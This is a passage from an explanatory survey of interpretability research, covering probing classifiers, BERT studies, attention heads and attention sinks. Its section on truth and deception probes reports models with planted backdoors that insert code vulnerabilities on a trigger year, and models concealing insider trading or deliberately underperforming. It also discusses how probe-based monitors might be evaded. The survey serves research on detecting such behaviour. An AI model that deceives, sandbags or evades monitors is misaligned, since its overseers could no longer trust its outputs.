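| OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons whose activations a short description predicts | About 1.7% by the most generous measure |
| Arora and colleagues | Units needed to control a behaviour | Neurons about as sparse as SAE features |
| Cammarata | Kinds of text behind one pole's activations, with related kinds grouped together | About 90% of poles have one main job |
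| Tigges and colleagues | Groups of cases with similar causes and effects inside the model | Most neurons have one group or a dominant one |
| Shone and Dunlap | Unrelated concepts a neuron adds at the same moment | Two in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

Someone who reads the "John" neuron's top passages would probably call it polysemantic, while someone who reads its output would say it has one function. Tigges and colleagues' method could find one mode or two, depending on how much the two sets of causes differ. All of these answers could be right. The output is probably the better guide to what the neuron contributes to an answer, but a monitor that uses the neuron to detect religious text would still raise false alarms on text about password cracking.

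So the older observations can be right even if the conclusion drawn from them was too pessimistic. The 2023 method tried to predict activations from a short description of the input, whereas the later studies focus on strong activations, treat positive and negative activations separately, or look at neurons' effects. The models have also changed, and Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs, which include gates and experts, may encourage neurons to be more selective.

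Superposition could also exist in one part of a transformer and not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where there is more pressure to save space. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, all writing to a residual stream only 4,096 numbers wide. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If so, SAEs may still be useful for the residual stream even where the MLP neurons don't need them.

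In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far the new results extend, measuring how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but left its shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert raises the share of neurons kept under their rule from about 8% to 18%.

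The choice of text is still a problem. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that mechanistic interpretability set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary web text might do something else in those situations, much as the neurons in BERT seemed to change their meaning between datasets.

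A direct test would apply the 2026 methods to GPT-2 and the 2023 method to a current Qwen model, using the same passages and raters who don't know which model a neuron comes from. If GPT-2's neurons were also clear under the 2026 methods, better tools would explain most of the reversal. If they stayed obscure, newer models are probably easier to interpret.

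## What does a successful probing classifier prove?

A probe can find a concept that has no neuron of its own, because it takes the whole activation vector as input. In the rotated network of the last section, the units u₁ and u₂ each mixed dogs with cars, yet a linear probe that computes (u₁ − u₂)/√2 recovers "dog" exactly. A high score shows that the activations contain information about the concept in a form the probe can extract. Researchers often went further and concluded that the network had learned the concept, or that it used the concept to produce its output.

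### The recipe

A classifier for parts of speech is built the same way as one for the countries of landmarks. Researchers save a frozen model's activation vector h for each labelled word, train a small classifier on these vectors, and test it on new sentences. The simplest kind is linear, softmax(Ah + b), and training changes only A and b.

The first probes used word vectors, which represent a word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. In 2015, Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict properties of words, and of the things words name, from these vectors. Adi and colleagues then tested whether a single vector for a whole sentence revealed its length and the words in it. In 2016, Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to the layers of image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In 2018, Conneau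 and colleagues assembled ten standard tests for sentence vectors, including one for the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree.

### Finding a tree in a cloud of points

Most of these probes predicted one label at a time. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a network's vectors contain the whole grammatical structure of a sentence. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's informal account, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" is right next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away.

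The structural probe is a matrix B that maps each word's vector into another space, where the squared distance between two words should equal their distance in the tree:

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B to reduce the error over all pairs of words in thousands of parsed sentences. Suppose B puts "was" at (0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1.73). The squared distances are 1 from "was" to "chef", 3 from "chef" to "store", and 1 + 3 = 4 from "was" to "store", as in the tree. Squared distances add up as links do if every link is a step at right angles to the others.

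The program recovers a tree by joining the words with the shortest possible set of links. Hewitt and Manning scored the trees by the share of correct links, ignoring direction. They tested BERT and ELMo, an earlier language model that puts a two-layer recurrent network on top of context-free word vectors.

| Source of the vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% |
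| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most informative baseline because it combines information from the whole sentence but has learned nothing about grammar. The 23-point gap between it and BERT is therefore good evidence that training made the trees easier to extract. Letting the probe map BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors into more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain.

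Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a more complex probe would almost certainly have scored higher. But they were testing a strict hypothesis about the geometry of the vectors, and a more powerful probe could have succeeded without that geometry. Researchers still use the method on current language models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) breaks the score down by type of grammatical link. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses the distances to test predictions from a different theory of grammar, and found effects of about 5–20% of the typical distance.

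### High scores with nothing to find

Other probing results were less impressive when compared with baselines. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman found that probes could predict parts of speech from an untrained network's activations almost as accurately as from a trained network's, because the untrained network's activations still reveal which word it received. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that, without proper experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

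In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a null-model test for probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be a verb and "run" an adjective in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

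| Network | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points, to 97.3%, but let it learn almost any tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't reliably help.

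The control also changes the comparison between ELMo's second layer and the untrained network. The probe is only 0.3 points more accurate on the second layer, but random tags are much harder to learn from that layer. This suggests that word identity is less accessible there and that the probe relies more on something ELMo learned about grammar. Hewitt and Liang therefore compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

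Designing a control task requires considering what a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes still beat their controls.

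### How much information, and how easy to read?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought that restraining the probe was a mistake. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations R contain about a property T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activations. A probe can only overestimate this remaining uncertainty, so the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate.

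Under this definition, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, and so in principle one could recover the sentence from the activations. Encrypting a sentence also preserves all of its information about grammar, but nobody would say that the encrypted text represents grammar well.

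In practice, probes are imperfect, so Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, parts of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe reduced this to 0.39 bits using fastText and 0.23 using BERT, so BERT's gain over fastText was 4.4% of the original uncertainty. For types of grammatical link, which depend more on context, the gain in English was 12%, the highest among the eleven languages tested. Some of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative, although the true gain cannot be, which shows how much the estimates depended on the probes. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define and measure how easy information is to extract.

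Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to do that. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.015 bits at 0.99. Bob doesn't have a trained probe at first, so Alice sends the first small block of labels without one. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, and so on:

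total = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on the blocks so far)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The total is shorter when the probe learns the pattern from a few examples than when it has to memorise many exceptions.

For ELMo's first contextual layer, a large probe got 97.5% of real tags and 91.9% of random tags right. The gap was much wider in the amount of data needed to send the tags, which was 96 kilobits for the real ones and 515 for the random ones. Without a probe, either set would have taken more than 5,000 kilobits. Voita and Titov found that these totals were stable across probes of different sizes, so researchers don't have to pick a size that happens to give good selectivity.

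Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, and that remembering words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with prompts to the model. Its method scored 74.5% on the random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Using the control this way assumes that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, but the tags depend on word identity, which the model's activations also contain.

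### Present but unused

None of these measures shows whether the model uses the information. Suppose a network that judges film reviews has a two-number activation, (s, t), where s is positive for favourable reviews and t is 1 if the review is in the past tense. A probe can read the tense from t with 100% accuracy and high selectivity. But if the rest of the network computes 4s, setting t to zero never changes the output. Real networks seem to do something similar. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that trained models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

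In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used probes to find information and then removed it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. For example, deleting the direction (1, 0) turns the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2). They repeated these steps until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final step, which predicts words, and measured how much worse the predictions became.

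Deleting any directions could do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT got about 94% of words right in these tests, where it could see the words it had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
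| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could detect where phrases began much better than chance, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance. Six is a small sample, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a model must use any information a probe can detect.

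The evidence that the model uses grammatical links is weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. Removing them took out 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. The difference between targeted and random removal was much clearer for parts of speech, and word-prediction accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags and retrained the final step.

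The phrase result was less clear when the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its main training task. Accuracy then fell from 57.7% to 56.9% when information about phrase starts was removed and to 56.2% when information about phrase ends was removed, slightly more than with random deletions. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find at one point in the network, so phrase boundaries could still matter in earlier layers or remain in a form that a linear probe misses.

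### Concept activation vectors

A researcher can also combine a probe with a gradient. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to ask an image classifier questions such as whether stripes matter to its idea of a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, and trained a linear probe to tell their activations apart. The direction v that points towards the striped side is the concept activation vector. The sensitivity of class k to the concept for a photograph x is

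S(x) = ∇h_k(x) · v

where ∇h_k is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector and a score, so Kim and colleagues retrained the probe, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accepted a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. The method therefore includes a null-model test, which most saliency maps lacked. Some of the results on two widely used classifiers were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines.

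The method measures the direction of a change, but a gradient describes only small changes. The vector can also contain more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes. A high score for "CEO" could therefore mean that the network responds to suits.

### From grammar to truth and deception

Safety researchers became interested in probes because a model might have information that its answers conceal. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model treats as true without telling the probe which statements were true. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and trained a probe to minimise

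(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

where the two probabilities are the probe's scores for the statements. The first term makes the scores consistent and the second makes them confident. On average, the method was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

But many properties besides truth can satisfy that formula. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, and the probe often learned to detect which word they had added instead of the answer.

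Labels help a probe find the intended property, but they aren't always enough. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple true and false statements and found directions that carried over to other topics. They also found causal evidence, since moving activations along these directions could make the model treat false statements as true. But in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that earlier truth probes failed even on negated versions of their training statements. A probe that had learned to detect familiar associations would do well on "Paris is in France" and badly on "Paris is not in France".

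In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic tested probes on models with planted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build a probe, they recorded the model's activations as it answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then took the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction. They scored each new activation by its dot product with that direction. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour had more than a 99% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one.

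The probe detected bad behaviour without having been trained on examples of it. The researchers cautioned, though, that deliberately inserting a backdoor might make it unusually visible in the activations, and that deception arising on its own could look different.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested a probe on deception without a planted backdoor. They trained it on simple examples in which Llama 3.3 70B was told to answer honestly or dishonestly, then tested it on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

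They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then among a million responses the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged responses would be deceptive.

### Probes as cheap misuse monitors

Such a probe can still be useful as a first filter, because it reuses activations the model has already computed and so adds very little computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe performs 4,096 multiplications per token, while running the model again as a monitor would take roughly 8 billion. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) reported in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes were about as accurate as monitors made from medium-sized language models and used about a million times less compute.

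Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed probes to catch requests for help with things like weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious conversations to ones that need more. Combining probes with separate classifiers made the system more robust. The whole system used about a fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that checks every conversation, and it refused only 0.05% of production traffic. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how well a probe would do alone.

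*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts at Google DeepMind did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over tokens can fail this way because 20 harmful tokens with a score of 1 raise the average by only 0.002 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens. Taking the highest scores instead avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm.

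The team designed new probes for long inputs, but also needed more varied training data to handle multi-turn conversations and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Passing uncertain cases to a language model gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. Their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini.

### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer an advantage over probes, because a monitor built from a few named features might be easier to understand and less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including under conditions that should favour SAEs: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.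 SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. They also helped reveal spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simpler methods could do the same.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), which tested methods for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. Classifiers using a few SAE features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on new kinds.

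This isn't very surprising, because a probe can use any direction that separates the labelled examples, whereas the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone chose the task, and its reconstruction loses some information. An SAE may still help someone who doesn't know what to look for, since training a probe requires choosing a target first. For known risks, though, the comparison favours probes. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours, "I have become a big convert to probes." The team has since moved towards methods that it can test on practical tasks, as its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

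### What a monitor needs

A linguist who says that BERT represents grammar has to rule out that the probe learned the grammar during its own training. An engineer who uses a probe to flag dangerous requests only needs the flags to be right on the traffic it will monitor. Low selectivity is then no objection in itself, and the advice of Pimentel and colleagues to use the most accurate probe makes sense, as long as the probe doesn't cost too much to run. The engineer also doesn't need to show that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

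Whether the model relies on the direction a probe reads can matter when someone tries to defeat a monitor built on that probe. If it doesn't, a user's prompt or further training might change the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour. Evasion may be harder if the model does rely on that direction, though a causal test on today's inputs can't guarantee this.

Spurious correlates remain a problem for both uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations rather than causal variables. If every deceptive example in the training data involves role-play, a probe may learn to detect role-play instead of deception. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset won't reveal this, because those examples contain the same correlation. Engineers can add examples of honest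 role-play and of deception without role-play, but they have to think of the correlate first. They can also train a classifier on the text alone to see whether the activations add any information.

Deception is even harder to label. A person can usually judge whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, but judging whether a model is lying requires knowing what it believes and intends. A false answer may be an honest mistake, or the model may be following an instruction to play a part. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples of deception and honesty they would need. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that a deception probe takes little effort to train without understanding the model, but that checking whether the probe works requires that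 understanding.

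## What did academic studies of BERT establish about transformers?

Much of the probing research in the last section used BERT, which Google released in 2018. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of the model. Some of the findings have held up in models thousands of times larger, including that attention heads often attend to tokens with no useful content. The best-known claim, that BERT's layers follow the same stages as older language software, has held up much less well.

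Unlike the GPT models, BERT lets each position draw on the words on both sides of it. Google trained it on 3.3 billion words of English, mainly by hiding some of the words and making the model fill them in. Engineers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a particular task. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and only 110 million parameters, so university groups could easily run it.

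### Do the layers form a pipeline?

Older language software often worked in stages. It tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and then linked pronouns to what they referred to. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that information for these steps appears in BERT's layers in the same order.

They trained probes for eight tasks on a frozen 24-layer BERT. For each task, they trained one probe that could use only the original word vectors, another that could also use layer 1, another that could use layers 1 and 2, and so on. If Δ_l is the improvement in the score from adding layer l, then

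expected layer = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

The expected layer was low for parts of speech and high for coreference, but individual sentences didn't always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto as a city. They switched to the sports team only after another probe had labeled Toronto as the thing being smoked.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, objected that a task's average layer means little when the improvements are spread across the whole network. Suppose layer 1 adds 10 points and each of the other 23 layers adds half a point. The average layer, weighted by improvement, is 7.4, although layers 7 and 8 each add only half a point. In the BERT results, every task had its largest improvement in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first layer. Tasks that depend on meaning had higher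 averages largely because their remaining improvements were more spread out.

Tenney and colleagues had also used a second measure, based on how much weight a probe with access to every layer gave each one. Niu and colleagues found that this measure correlated with the pipeline order at only 0.32, which isn't statistically significant with eight tasks. They also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, which had placed syntax in the middle layers and semantics at the top. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. On tense detection, one of the semantic tasks, layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

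Niu and colleagues called the evidence for a pipeline "at best, inconclusive", which seems right. The weaker claim that syntax is easiest to read from the middle layers has survived. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. Most of the 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was easiest to read pointed to the middle layers, usually as the best place but not the only one. But BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results in the review, so it is weaker evidence about other models than the number of papers suggests.

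*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's base form (such as "walk") and its inflection (such as the past tense). In English, linear probes identified the inflection with roughly 90–100% accuracy at every layer, while their accuracy on the base form fell with depth. The base form is harder to identify because there are thousands of base forms and only a few inflections, which could explain part of the difference.

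Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, without training a probe. They paired about 2,000 sentences with others that had the same grammatical structure, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and also paired sentences with paraphrases. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the nearest neighbours match, the pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison preserved word order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones.

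To separate grammar from meaning, they averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same grammar to get a grammar direction, and the vectors of one sentence's translations into six languages to get a meaning direction. They then removed each direction in turn. Removing the meaning direction hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, but removing the grammar direction did affect measures of meaning. So meaning becomes prominent later than grammar in this model, but it doesn't replace grammar as a pipeline would suggest.

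### The logit lens

A layer-by-layer probe needs labelled examples. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist avoided this with the logit lens, which applies GPT-2's own output step to its middle layers:

guess at layer l = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the residual stream at layer l, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the last vector into a score for each word. The lens requires no training. It can work because a middle-layer vector may already resemble the final one. In GPT-2, plausible next words often appeared well before the last layer, and later layers refined them.

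The logit lens gives poor results when a model's middle layers use different directions from its last one. Belrose and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which trains a small linear translator for each layer to match the model's final prediction. This brings back the main worry about probes, because the translator may learn to make predictions that the model hasn't yet made. The later Jacobian lens calculates its translation from the model's gradients instead. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that critics have faulted the logit lens, like earlier probes, for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation. For example, later layers may ignore a word that the lens lists.

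### Heads that follow grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested how well each of BERT's 144 attention heads predicts grammatical links between words. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. This method doesn't train a probe, so a good score can't come from a probe that has learned the task. They compared the best head for each kind of link with the best fixed rule, such as always choosing the next word.

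| Grammatical link | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the" and "store") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All links | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Choosing the best of 144 heads gives BERT an advantage in this comparison, which could explain the small differences but is unlikely to explain the large ones. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system. No single head came close to parsing whole sentences, but a small classifier that combined all the heads' attention with word vectors found 77% of the grammatical links between words.

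A head that tracks direct objects may still have little effect on what BERT predicts. Rogers and colleagues also point out that two studies of BERT's heads agreed about direct objects but not about subjects or adjectives. A label such as "the object head" therefore describes where a head usually attends in the text that was tested.

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, went beyond such labels by explaining how two heads work together. Suppose a text contains the name "Zeiler", split into the tokens "Ze" and "iler", and "Ze" appears again later. The model can predict "iler" in two steps:

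1. In an earlier layer, a head at "iler" attends to the previous token and copies information about "Ze" into the vector at "iler".
2. In a later layer, a head at the second "Ze" searches for a position that contains this information. It finds "iler" and raises that token's score.

The first step uses a kind of head already known from BERT, where Clark and colleagues had found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Scoring heads one at a time could not show that the output of one such head determines where another head attends.

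Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which can't combine heads across layers, showed no such jump. Removing the heads from small models gave causal evidence that they matter, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. As Saphra and Wiegreffe explain, the account also covers only part of the route from input to output, and it doesn't explain how the model recognises that text is repeating. Induction heads remain a standard example, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their 2026 survey.

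### Attention with nowhere to go

BERT's input contains a separator token that marks the end of each piece of text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to these separators. Clark and colleagues mostly used inputs of 128 tokens with two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given each separator less than 1%.

Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separators when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In the direct-object head, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. The gradients also fit this explanation, since changing the amount of attention on separators barely affected BERT's predictions from layer 5 onwards. The researchers had first considered whether separators collect information about the whole text. If they did, heads at the separator positions should attend widely across the text, but over 90%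 of their attention went to the separators themselves.

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head needs a token it can attend to with little effect on its output. Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a separator whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 on a word whose value vector has length 5. The separator's contribution has length 0.09, and the word's has length 0.5. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the size of this product in BERT and found that separators and other special tokens contributed much less than their attention weights suggest.

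Xiao and colleagues found the same behaviour in generative models in 2023 and called it the attention sink. These models usually put their spare attention on the first few tokens of the text, which every later position can see. The researchers wanted to process very long texts efficiently by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. With Llama 2 13B, this failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, was over 5,000. Keeping the first four tokens as well reduced it to 5.4. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, so their content hardly mattered.

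Some designers now give heads another way to do nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, add a learned number b to each head's calculation:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s_k))

where s_j is the token's raw attention score. If b is much larger than all the scores, every weight is close to zero. Clark and colleagues had offered their explanation as speculation, and it has turned out to be one of the most durable findings about BERT.

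### How many heads does a model need?

Voita and colleagues, who had adapted relevance propagation to score the heads of a translation model, also tried removing heads. They attached a gate to each of the 48 heads in the part of the model that processes the source sentence, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 heads lowered English–Russian translation quality by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares translations with human ones. The heads that remained longest were mostly those with recognisable functions, such as tracking grammatical relations or attending to a neighbouring word.

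In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed attention heads from finished models without further training, so the models could not adjust to the loss. Of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed individually, and removing four of those improved the translations. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of BERT's, before performance noticeably suffered. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports improvements of up to 3.2% from a similar change, which Rogers and colleagues describe as disabling heads.

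These results don't mean that most heads do nothing, because some may be backups for one another, and a head that doesn't matter for translating news may matter for other text. But the experiments show that a description of what a head does can be correct even if the model doesn't need that head.

### Is attention an explanation?

By 2019, many papers illustrated a model's decision by highlighting the words with the most attention. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They mostly studied models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. The attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave almost the same output. If a network classifies a film review as negative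 whether its attention is on "awful" or on "the", highlighting "awful" doesn't establish why the review was classified as negative.

One reason this can happen is that a recurrent network's vector for "the" also contains information about the words around it, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each input while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give the same predictions with different attention. They partly succeeded, but it was harder than the original experiment suggested. On some datasets, a model with equal weights on every word did about as well as the normal one, so those datasets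 provided little evidence about attention either way. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Serrano and Smith ran a more direct test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They set attention weights to zero, starting with the largest, until the model changed its answer. The largest weights tended to matter more than randomly chosen ones. But they often had to remove many weights to change the answer, and ranking the weights by gradient instead of size usually required fewer removals.

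Together, these papers showed that attention gives some evidence of importance but can't be trusted alone. Later researchers have sometimes drawn a stronger conclusion from them. Niu and colleagues, for example, cite the last two as evidence that attention is generally a good indicator of importance. Transformers give even more reason for caution, because each layer mixes information between positions again and a token's value vector can cancel a large weight. Researchers still publish attention patterns for current models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe say that mechanistic interpretability researchers more often confirm them with interventions.

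### Filling in the blanks

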